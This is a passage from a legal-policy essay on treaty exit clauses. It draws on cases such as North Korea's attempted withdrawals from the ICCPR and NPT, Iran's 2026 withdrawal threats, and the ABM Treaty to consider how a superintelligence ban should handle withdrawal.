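If a superintelligence ban had no exit clause and one party wanted to leave, that party would probably use Waldock's method and argue from the nature of the treaty. It could say that multilateral arms control treaties commonly have exit clauses, so states regard a right to leave as a normal part of such treaties and must have taken it for granted here. The other parties could reply, as Castrén did, that drafters who knew of those clauses and did not include one must have meant to exclude withdrawal.

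The other parties could also cite Waldock's report, which put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely, but it would give them limited support. The Convention does not contain his lists, and he wrote the report a few months before states concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose exit clause became a model for later arms treaties.

The case against exit would still be stronger than the case for it, especially if the text called the ban permanent. A clause giving the ban unlimited duration would help that case but would not settle whether members could leave. The negotiating record might matter more. If the conference had voted down a proposed exit clause, the departing state would find it hard to prove that everyone had intended to allow exit.

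A dispute over whether a state may withdraw could easily outlast the breakout time, even if the legal case is good. If the departing state was right, it would have to comply for another twelve months, which is longer than many arms treaties require. If it was wrong, it would remain bound but might already have stopped complying. Drafters who want to rule out withdrawal would do better to prohibit it expressly, although Waldock noted that treaties with such a prohibition normally run for a fixed term of years.

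### North Korea announces its withdrawal

North Korea joined the Covenant in 1981. Its second report on how it was carrying out its obligations was due in 1987 but had not arrived ten years later, despite seventeen reminders, according to *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* (Evatt, 1998). Elizabeth Evatt was then a member of the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant.

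In August 1997 a different United Nations body, the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, considered a resolution on North Korea that referred to allegations of mass internment, called on the government to respect the right to leave the country, and asked it to submit its overdue report. North Korea warned that it would have to withdraw from the Covenant if the resolution passed. The Sub-Commission adopted it on 21 August by thirteen votes to nine, with three abstentions.

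Two days later the North Korean foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, wrote to the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. His letter appears in English in the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997). Kim called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule or procedure on leaving treaties could restrict. He also wrote that North Korea already gave its people far more rights than the Covenant required and would continue to do so. He did not claim that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or that the Covenant's nature implied a right to withdraw.

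In a second letter, in October, North Korea said that it had no difficulty with the Covenant itself and demanded that those responsible declare the resolution null and void. The withdrawal therefore looks more like a protest against criticism than an attempt to escape a particular duty. It resembles the withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe as attempts to bargain.

### Why the United Nations refused

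The Secretariat answered with a legal memorandum on 23 September. North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention, and the Convention does not apply to treaties concluded before it came into force. The Secretariat applied Article 56 anyway because it regarded the Convention as reflecting customary law, a view the Human Rights Committee later shared. Their agreement supports treating Article 56 as custom, a question Helfer leaves open.

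The Secretariat found no sign that anyone had discussed withdrawal during the long negotiations. But Article 41 of the Covenant lets a state withdraw its optional acceptance of complaints by other states. The Optional Protocol on individual complaints, which the same negotiators drew up alongside the Covenant, has an exit clause, and so does the convention on racial discrimination that the General Assembly had adopted a year earlier. The Secretariat concluded that the negotiators had left an exit clause out of the Covenant on purpose.

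The Secretariat also denied that the Covenant's nature implied a right to leave. It cited Waldock's list of treaties that continue indefinitely, which included general treaties developing international law, and argued that human rights treaties express universal values from which states should not retreat. It found no fundamental change of circumstances either, because a resolution by a body outside the Covenant did not alter what the Covenant required. The only remaining route was Article 54, which allows a party to leave if all the others consent.

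In November the Secretary-General sent the correspondence to all the parties, then about 140 states. Denmark replied that it did not consent, and Helfer cites an account that other states replied similarly. Waldock had once proposed that a party which raised no objection within twelve months should be treated as agreeing. The Vienna Convention has no such rule, so a state seeking consent under Article 54 cannot count the other parties' silence as agreement.

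The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)*, prepared in response, relied on the same neighbouring provisions to show that the omission was deliberate. It added that the Covenant lacks the temporary character of treaties that members may leave, because it turns the universal rights of the 1948 Universal Declaration into treaty obligations. Unlike the Secretariat, the Committee also argued that the rights in the Covenant belong to the people living in a state's territory, who keep them if the government changes, the state breaks up, or the state later tries to take them away.

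The Secretariat's and the Committee's legal theories were closer than Helfer suggests, because the Secretariat rejected both of Article 56's exceptions before it turned to consent. The main difference is that the Secretariat thought all the other parties together could have released North Korea. The Committee did not mention that possibility, and its argument leaves little room for it, since governments cannot give away rights that belong to other people. But the Committee did not discuss Article 54 directly, and its general comments, though influential, are not binding.

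Both bodies inferred that the omission was deliberate mainly from what the same negotiators had written elsewhere, which is the argument Castrén made in 1963. It is persuasive here because the same people, working at the same time, wrote an exit clause for the Protocol and none for the Covenant. A superintelligence treaty might also have a companion agreement, such as a protocol on inspections. If only the protocol had an exit clause, the parties could argue that its absence from the main ban was deliberate. The Secretariat's use of Waldock's abandoned list might also matter, because disarmament treaties were on it too.

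### What North Korea did next

North Korea did not get the resolution annulled, but it began cooperating with the Committee again in late 1999, according to *Scrutinizing North Korea’s Record on Civil and Political Rights* on the website 38 North. It submitted the overdue report and took part in the Committee's examination of it in 2001. Helfer quotes a legal textbook's conclusion that North Korea appeared to accept that it could not leave the treaty on its own.

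North Korea's later conduct makes that conclusion doubtful. It replied to the Committee's observations in 2002 and then stopped engaging with the Committee. Its third report was due in January 2004 and was still outstanding when 38 North reviewed the record in 2021. The government never formally reversed its notice of withdrawal. In 2014 a North Korean human rights association listed the treaties under which the country submits reports and left out the Covenant. In 38 North's view, the government in effect no longer considers itself a party.

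Over the same period North Korea did report, often late, to the committees on children's rights, women's rights and disability, so it was not simply refusing to deal with human rights bodies. It seems to have chosen the treaties whose subjects it found less threatening. A government that can choose in this way can abandon a treaty without formally leaving it.

The legal ruling still had some effect. Because North Korea remained a party, the Committee could start a new review in 2021 and send it a list of questions without waiting for a report. Under a superintelligence ban, the other parties could likewise still treat forbidden research as a breach and respond, though having legal grounds to respond would not by itself stop the research.

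The missing exit clause can affect a government that takes legal advice seriously, as it did in the Netherlands. In 1987 the Committee ruled in two Dutch cases that the Covenant forbids discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate, not only in the exercise of the Covenant's other rights. The Dutch government faced substantial changes to its social security laws and considered leaving. Its lawyers advised that it could not, and Evatt reports that it took the idea no further. A similar complaint could arise under an AI ban if a supervisory body gradually widened its definition of superintelligence. Without an exit clause, a state that disagreed would have to challenge the interpretation from inside the treaty.

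### Whether a ban on a technology can belong to the people

The Committee's argument that rights belong to the people appeals to supporters of a permanent ban because it would prevent a later government from trading the protection away. But the argument depends on the Covenant giving individuals rights against their own government. Arms treaties set out what states owe each other, and although people everywhere may benefit from them, they usually have no rights of their own under them.

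Drafters could try to supply that feature by declaring that every person has a right not to be exposed to superintelligence and letting individuals bring complaints. Or lawyers might argue that the ban implements the right to life, which the Covenant already protects. A government that withdrew from the ban would then still have a duty to guard against lethal AI. That duty would be less definite than the ban, however, since a government could claim to protect life by building superintelligence carefully, or by building it before a hostile state did.

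The Committee's reasoning is also hard to apply to a superintelligence ban, because it concerns the rights of people living in the state's own territory. If a state left the Covenant, most of the harm would fall on those people, including minorities whom a majority vote would not protect. Leaving a superintelligence ban would also endanger people in every other country, who had no say in the decision. That is a stronger reason to restrict exit, but it rests on harm to outsiders and doesn't require the ban to belong to the departing state's own people.

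Those people might want different things. A prisoner loses nothing when the law protects other prisoners from torture, but a patient whom a safe superintelligence might have cured does lose something when the law forbids building one. The ban protects later generations from one risk but takes away an option, so Jefferson's complaint about binding the living applies to it more strongly than to a guarantee of fair trials. Calling the ban a right of the people would not settle that conflict.

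The Committee's point about temporary character applies better to an AI ban. If the treaty describes superintelligence as something humanity should never build, the ban is plainly not temporary. If the treaty says instead that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, a state might argue that the parties intended the ban to last only until someone did. Even then, the natural conclusion would be that the ban should end for everyone at that point, not that each party could leave when it chose.

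The Committee argued that protection stays with the territory when a state breaks up. The same rule would be useful in a ban on superintelligence, because if a country with large data centres divided in two, the other parties would want both successors to remain bound. But the Committee's reasoning concerned individual rights, so a ban could not count on it, and the drafters would need to plan for accession by new states.

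### The death penalty protocol and the Philippines

Among human rights treaties, the closest parallel to a permanent ban is the Second Optional Protocol to the Covenant, which states adopted in 1989. Its parties may not execute anyone and must take all necessary measures to abolish the death penalty. A state may make an exception only when it joins, and only for the most serious military crimes in wartime. The Protocol has no exit clause. In the same general comment, the Human Rights Committee stated that the Protocol's drafters left the clause out deliberately, and concluded that no party may withdraw.

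The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 2006 and ratified the Protocol the following year. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after promising to bring executions back, and in March 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill restoring capital punishment for drug offences. The bill stalled in the Senate. Had it become law, the Philippines would have been in breach of the Protocol and could not lawfully have withdrawn from it.

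Duterte's government did withdraw from another treaty, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which has an exit clause. It gave notice in March 2018, and the Philippines' membership ended a year later. It never gave notice of withdrawal from the Protocol. The contrast suggests that an exit clause affects what governments attempt, but it is only one case. Duterte also had a more urgent reason to leave the Rome Statute, because the Court's prosecutor had just opened a preliminary examination of killings in his campaign against drugs. And since the death penalty bill failed, his government never had to choose between a death penalty law and the Protocol.

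The case also shows that a legislature can set aside a permanent ban by passing a contrary law, even if the country never withdraws from the treaty. If a law restored the death penalty, the other parties would have time to protest before the first execution, and a later government could repeal the law. A parliament that legalized work on superintelligence might not get the same chance to reconsider.

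### An arms treaty that nobody can easily leave

Some treaties outside human rights also lack exit clauses. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, had none, and neither does the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977. Parties to the convention promise not to use techniques such as artificial earthquakes or storms as weapons against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Article VII gives the convention unlimited duration. Other articles provide for amendments and review conferences, but none deals with withdrawal. The United States, Russia and China are all parties.

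The great powers have therefore been willing to join a ban on a form of warfare with no expiry date and no withdrawal clause. They gave up very little, because the methods it covers were mostly speculative in 1977 and largely remain so, and it forbids only hostile use. States may still carry out research and modify the environment for peaceful purposes. No party has had a strong reason to leave, so it is untested whether the lack of a withdrawal clause would keep a state in the convention.

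A superintelligence ban would also forbid something that does not yet exist, which might make early agreement easier, as it did in 1977. But it would have to forbid development as well as hostile use, because its supporters fear losing control of the system itself. Governments also expect far more from advanced AI than they did from steering hurricanes. The 1977 convention is therefore a good precedent for the wording of a ban, but weak evidence of whether states would accept one.

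If a party tried to leave the 1977 convention, Article 56 would apply as customary law, as it did to North Korea, because the convention was concluded before the Vienna Convention entered into force. Waldock would have treated the 1977 convention as continuing in force indefinitely. Under the final text of Article 56, the other parties could argue against the withdrawal by citing the convention's stated duration and the exit clauses in other arms treaties of the period. They would probably win, though no court has decided such a case.

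### States that left anyway

In 1971 Senegal denounced two of the four 1958 conventions on the law of the sea, one on the territorial sea and the other on fishing. Neither had an exit clause, and the omission was clearly deliberate. The conference that drafted them had rejected an exit clause for a codifying convention by 32 votes to 12, and for the fishing convention by 25 to 6, with many abstentions each time. Instead, it allowed any party to ask for a revision after five years and left the United Nations General Assembly to decide how to respond.

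Senegal's president complained that the conventions benefited richer, better-equipped countries, while poorer ones could only watch foreign fleets overfish the waters next to theirs. Britain did not accept the denunciation as valid, replying that no party could denounce the conventions unilaterally. But Senegal did not return to its old obligations. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has since largely replaced the earlier treaties, gives coastal states rights over fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore and includes an exit clause. Many developing countries had demanded such changes, so Senegal's denunciation was not a major cause of them. Countries could make a similar complaint about a superintelligence ban if they believed it preserved the lead of those already ahead in AI.

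In January 1965, after its adversary Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council, Indonesia announced that it was leaving the United Nations. The Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia had a stronger case than North Korea later did that the parties intended to allow withdrawal. The founding conference in 1945 had left the clause out for psychological reasons, according to Waldock, but declared that the organization would not force a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to withdraw. Indonesia returned in 1966, accepted that it had only interrupted its participation, and paid part of the dues for the time it was away. This let both sides avoid deciding whether the departure had been lawful.

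An AI ban could adapt the World Health Organization's approach to withdrawal. The organization's founders left out an exit clause because they thought that fighting disease required every country to take part. In a separate declaration, they recognized one exception: a member could leave if an amendment it had not accepted changed its rights and obligations. The Soviet Union and eight other eastern European states nevertheless walked out, but later returned. Under the same rule, a superintelligence ban would not let states leave merely because they had changed their minds, but it would protect them from a majority that rewrote the treaty. It would also create a risk that the health organization did not face, because a state that wanted to build superintelligence could wait for such an amendment, refuse it and leave lawfully.

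## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: leaving when supreme interests are at stake

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, expressly gives its members the right to withdraw, unlike the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. North Korea invoked that right in 1993, four years before it tried to leave the Covenant.

The NPT sets different duties for two groups of parties. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, so the treaty does not bind them.

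### The exit clause, phrase by phrase

Article X.1 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text issued by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA) allows a party to withdraw when it judges that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, with a statement of the events. Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause. Most of the wording comes from the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) explains how the negotiators arrived at each part.

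The clause opens by recognizing that a party withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty". These words are a compromise between the two superpowers. The Soviet Union thought that a sovereign state could always leave a treaty without a clause permitting it, and worried that a detailed clause would imply that states could leave only in the way described. The United States insisted on a clause, arguing that the Senate would not ratify the treaty without one. The Soviet position was odd, because at the Vienna conference in 1968 the same government supported a presumption against withdrawal.

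The phrase "extraordinary events" replaced a list of three grounds for leaving the test ban that negotiators had discussed in 1963: a violation by another party, a test by an outsider that threatened a party's security, and an explosion that nobody could attribute. The Soviet Union did not want the text to single out China, which was close to testing its first bomb, so the drafters chose a general phrase that still covered it. When they reused the phrase in the NPT, neither superpower wanted to define it exactly. American officials stressed violations by other parties, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the outbreak of war and the break-up of NATO.

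The events a state cites to justify withdrawal must be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. A neighbour's secret bomb would qualify, but a currency crisis presumably would not, however severe. NATO's collapse could count because West Germany and Italy relied on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. The same phrase would exclude much less in a superintelligence ban. Superintelligence could do every kind of intellectual work, so it is related to almost everything, and a government could plausibly cite a war, an epidemic or an economic collapse.

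The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge for itself whether such events have occurred, though it must act in good faith and give its reasons. During the negotiations, Egypt objected to letting the state decide and wanted withdrawal to depend on an actual breach of the treaty, or on one state supplying another with nuclear weapons. Brazil and Nigeria wanted a looser clause. Brazil would have let a state leave over circumstances that "may arise", and Nigeria over a regional rival's failure to join.

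The duties to notify the Security Council and explain the decision were new in 1968. Brazil objected that the Council would include states outside the treaty, and Romania wanted to delete the requirement to state reasons. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may examine and judge the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. Mohamed Shaker, the historian of the negotiations on whom they mainly rely, called these duties "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action".

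Nielsen and Simpson also found that the negotiators seem to have thought little about a state leaving unprovoked. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports, though, that some American officials warned late in the negotiations that a country could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build weapons. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear work, and the enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. A superintelligence ban that allowed less capable AI would have the same weakness, because a member could lawfully accumulate chips, data and trained researchers before giving notice.

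### A fixed term followed by a collective choice

The superpowers' draft of August 1967 gave the treaty unlimited duration. Italy opposed this on 24 October, in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). The Italian delegate, Caracciolo, said that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity" and that few treaties had outlived a single generation. He argued that later generations would live with very different technology, and that a treaty that could not adjust would be more likely to break. Mill had made much the same case against the Black Sea clauses.

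Italy proposed a fixed term, leaving the number of years blank. The treaty would then renew automatically for every party that had not given notice six months before the term expired. Italy and West Germany also had practical reasons for wanting a limited term. They wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force, and they did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever while other states made no firm promise to disarm.

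To win them over, the superpowers accepted Article X.2. The treaty would run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. This was much firmer than Italy's plan, which would have let each state drop out when the term ended. The majority's decision would bind all parties except any that used the exit clause. The conference also could not end the treaty at once, since both options extended it.

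The conference met in New York in April and May 1995, when the treaty had 179 parties. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, well over the 90 needed for a majority. A group led by Indonesia proposed extension for fixed periods, and Mexico submitted a third text. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that the president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, observed that a majority clearly existed and declared indefinite extension adopted without a vote.

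Several delegations then put their disagreement on record. Malaysia, which would have preferred a secret ballot, denied that there was a consensus. Malaysia and Nigeria favoured extending the treaty for rolling periods of 25 years. Malaysia thought this would have kept the treaty in force indefinitely while giving the parties a legal basis for reviewing one another's performance. Both countries feared that the nuclear powers would have less reason to disarm once the treaty was permanent. Syria refused to agree to any extension unless Israel joined.

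Supporters of indefinite extension had secured it with promises that *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes as a package deal. The parties would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. By September 1996 they would finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They would also negotiate a treaty on fissile material for bombs, and the nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution endorsed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

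States adopted the test ban in 1996, but it is still not in force. They have never concluded the treaty on bomb material, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. The world's nuclear arsenals did shrink, from more than 40,000 warheads in 1995 to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War explains much of that. Iran's delegate called the treaty's indefinite extension "conditional". He had a point politically, since the parties agreed the package as politically binding, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But the sentence that extends the treaty contains no condition, so the extension does not lapse if the nuclear powers fail to keep the other promises.

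The non-nuclear states therefore gave up a legal right in exchange for political commitments. If they had chosen rolling periods, they could have reviewed the nuclear powers' record in 2020 and extended the treaty for a shorter time if they were dissatisfied. Since 1995 they have been able to change the treaty's terms only by amendment. Under Article VIII, a majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's governing board. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

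For a superintelligence ban, Article X.2 offers an alternative to both permanence and Mill's fixed term. The parties could bind themselves for a set period and decide together at the end, when they would know more about whether anyone could build such a system safely. No state could escape merely by declining to renew. Drafters would have to improve on the NPT by specifying what happens if no option wins a majority, which the NPT does not say. They would also have to decide whether a majority may make the ban permanent, as it did with the NPT in 1995, or only extend it for another term. Allowing only another term would be fairer to later generations, but it would give states that wanted to build superintelligence regular dates to campaign for ending the ban.

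### North Korea in 1993 and 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in IAEA inspectors in 1992. They found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that probably held nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had produced. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing the IAEA's demand and a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea.

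Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The threat to leave helped it win an agreement the following year, under which it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

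That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It blamed its withdrawal on American hostility and said it did not intend to build nuclear weapons.

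Neither the NPT nor the Vienna Convention mentions suspending a notice of withdrawal, but Article 68 of the Convention lets a state revoke one before it takes effect. North Korea's announcement of June 1993 seems better read as a revocation, which would mean that it had to give a new three months' notice and could not have left before 10 April 2003. The notice period exists so that other states can respond, and it would serve little purpose if a state could suspend it with one day left and resume it ten years later.

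Others argue that North Korea never left, because its reasons were inadequate or because a state in breach of a treaty should not be able to escape its obligations by withdrawing. The withdrawal clause gives that argument little support, since it lets a withdrawing state judge its own reasons and does not require that state to be in compliance. The other parties have never settled the matter. At their next meeting, in spring 2003, the chairman took charge of North Korea's nameplate to avoid a debate over whether to display it.

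The Security Council discussed the withdrawal on 9 April 2003, a day before even a fresh notice period would have ended, and could not agree on a statement. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Resolution 1718, adopted five days later, restricted trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods. It also demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and "return" to the treaty. The first demand suggests that North Korea might still be a member, while the second suggests that it had left.

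The sanctions did not bring North Korea back, and it has since tested five more weapons. Its first test came three years and nine months after it announced its withdrawal. During that time other states negotiated with it, and in 2005 it promised to rejoin, but they did not stop the programme. If a country withdrew from a superintelligence ban, other states might have less time to respond.

### Attempts to make leaving costlier

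After 2003, several governments looked for ways to discourage other states from following North Korea out of the treaty. The European Union and others brought proposals to the 2005 review conference. The simplest was to affirm that a state that leaves is still responsible for earlier breaches. This was already the rule under the Vienna Convention, but a reminder might weaken the belief that a state could cheat and then escape responsibility by withdrawing.

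Another proposal was for suppliers to require any country that left the NPT to return the nuclear equipment and material it had bought, or at least to keep them under permanent inspection. A standard inspection agreement with the IAEA lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty, so a reactor that a country bought with the help of its membership can become exempt from inspection three months after the country gives notice. The proposal would not have stopped North Korea, which made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself. It might work better for AI while a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips, although suppliers would need a way to disable chips that a government refused to return.

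A third group of proposals would have required the Security Council to meet automatically when a state gave notice of withdrawal, and to order inspections to check whether that state had complied with the treaty until then. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, wanted the Council to go further and adopt a binding rule in advance that would keep inspections in place in any country that withdrew after the agency had found it in breach. The permanent members would find it easier to agree on such a rule before they knew whether the next case would involve an ally.

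The Council adopted a weaker version in September 2009. In Resolution 1887 it promised to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay, and it affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier violations. It only encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back their equipment, and urged them to require buyers to accept continued inspections. It did not invoke its power to bind all states, and Article X.1 stayed as it was.

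The requirements for amendment explain part of this failure. A government planning to leave would have no reason to ratify a stricter clause, so an amendment would not bind the states it was meant for. The parties could instead agree at a review conference on how to interpret the existing clause, and a court could take that agreement into account. But review conferences work by consensus, and many non-aligned states oppose new limits on a right that the treaty describes as sovereign. They ask why they should accept stricter terms when the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Drafters of a superintelligence ban could avoid much of this resistance by writing the consequences of exit into the original text, before states have an existing right to protect.

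### Iran's threats and the 2026 Review Conference

Iran has been a party to the NPT since the start. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement, and the next day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing before the war ended that month. During the war, Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty. Some Iranian officials had long said that Iran would leave if European governments restored United Nations sanctions. Those governments restored the sanctions in September 2025, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

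The threats grew more serious after Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported on 28 March that a lawmaker had announced a fast-track bill to leave the treaty, although parliament had not met since the attacks began. According to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, the lawmaker, Malek Shariati, relied on Article X, quoting its words about extraordinary events. A spokesman for the parliamentary security committee said that membership had neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented repeated strikes on its facilities.

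Iran would have a better argument under the clause than North Korea had. Military attacks on inspected nuclear sites are plainly extraordinary and related to the treaty's subject. Iran's opponents would answer that it was already in breach. Iran would remain liable for any breach, but a breach would not by itself take away its right to withdraw.

Iran has so far used the right to withdraw as a bargaining tool. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the government had not decided whether to withdraw and that its choice would depend on what the United States did. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to the board the same weekend. In November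 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called an examination of withdrawal an unavoidable necessity, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*.

Parliament does not seem to have the final say. The head of its security committee said that once the leadership had decided, parliament would quickly pass a law to give officials legal cover (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). Russia and China, on whose support Iran depends, oppose withdrawal (Мельникова, 2026, *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, Izvestia). On 23 November the foreign ministry said that it had received no decision to leave (TASS, *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). Shortly before a regional summit in Tehran on 3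 and 4 December, its spokesman repeated that Iran was still a party to the treaty (Mehr News, *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*).

The notice period may itself discourage Iran from withdrawing. For three months after giving notice, it would still be bound by the treaty, and its enemies, who have already bombed it twice, would have a public warning that it might be about to build a weapon. A state leaving a superintelligence ban could face the same danger if others were prepared to attack its data centres. A long notice period would give the remaining parties time to act, but a state that expected an attack might prefer to cheat in secret rather than announce its departure.

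The war also contributed to the failure of the treaty's eleventh review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. American diplomats insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran rejected, objecting that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed too, the first over the promised Middle East zone and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Regular reviews were part of the deal that extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The parties have not agreed on the outcome of one since 2010, but the treaty remains in force.

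### The biological and chemical weapons bans

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have both had unlimited duration from the start, and their exit clauses are nearly the same as the NPT's. The chemical convention adds that leaving does not affect a state's duties under other international law, in particular the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons in war. Each convention has about 190 parties, and none is known to have withdrawn from either.

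This record is better evidence of membership than of compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft the biological convention and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had gone on using chlorine and sarin. Neither government gave notice of withdrawal. A state that can violate a ban in secret gains little by withdrawing, and would reveal its plans if it did.

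The two conventions differ most in how they check compliance. Inspectors under the chemical convention supervised the destruction of every declared stockpile, finishing in 2023. The biological convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. No state has left either treaty, so inspections do not appear to be what keeps states in, but they do help show whether members are complying.

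Equal treatment is a more plausible reason why no state has left either convention. Both conventions forbid the weapons to every party, so no government can complain that the rules favour its rivals. That complaint is common under the NPT, and the Iranian spokesman repeated it in late 2026 when he said that members with nuclear arsenals should have to justify them. But inequality can't explain much, because only one state has ever claimed to leave the NPT.

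The weapons' limited military value probably matters more. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because germs are slow and hard to control and it already had nuclear weapons. Gas does little against troops with protective equipment, though Iraq and Syria found it useful against people without any. Stigma reinforces the effect, because most governments regard these weapons as shameful and even a state that wanted them would face diplomatic consequences for saying so. The record also looks better because some of the states with the strongest interest in chemical weapons, including Egypt and North Korea, never joined and so could not withdraw.

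A superintelligence ban could copy the equal obligations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and its supporters could try to build a similar stigma. But those weapons have low military value, whereas governments already expect advanced AI to bring large military and economic advantages. A state that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would have a far stronger motive to leave than any party to either convention has had. The NPT is a closer comparison in this respect, because it also requires states to forgo something that many of them believe would make them safer. Nearly all of them have stayed, but many are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and no ally could offer a comparable substitute under a ban that left nobody with superintelligence.

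## The American and Russian arms treaties: how great powers leave

A ban on superintelligence would depend more on the few powerful states best able to build it than on states like North Korea. The best evidence of how such states leave arms treaties comes from the United States and Russia. The four treaties in the table are among those that have stopped binding the two countries since 2002.

| Treaty | In force | Duration | Right to leave | How it ended |
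|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Unlimited | Supreme-interests clause, six months' notice | American withdrawal, with no breach alleged |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Unlimited | Supreme-interests clause, six months' notice | American withdrawal after an alleged Russian breach |
| Treaty on Open Skies | Since 2002 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, no reasons required | American exit in 2020 and Russian exit in 2021; still in force for the other members |
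| New START | 2011–2026 | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Supreme-interests clause, three months' notice | Expiry |

### The ABM Treaty: leaving without alleging a breach

The ABM Treaty of 1972 let each country defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each area. A protocol of 1974 reduced this to one area. The negotiators feared that if either side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them to get through. The treaty required a review every five years and set up a joint commission to consider, among other things, changes in the strategic situation.

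President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States did not accuse Russia of any violation. It cited as "extraordinary events" that other states and groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. These developments concerned the treaty's subject, but they had built up over three decades. The requirement that events be "extraordinary" evidently does little to restrain a government that may decide for itself which events qualify.

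Bush first suggested that the two countries set the treaty aside together, but Russia refused, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Because the treaty had an exit clause, the United States could still leave on its own after waiting six months. Without that clause, Russia's refusal would have kept the United States bound.

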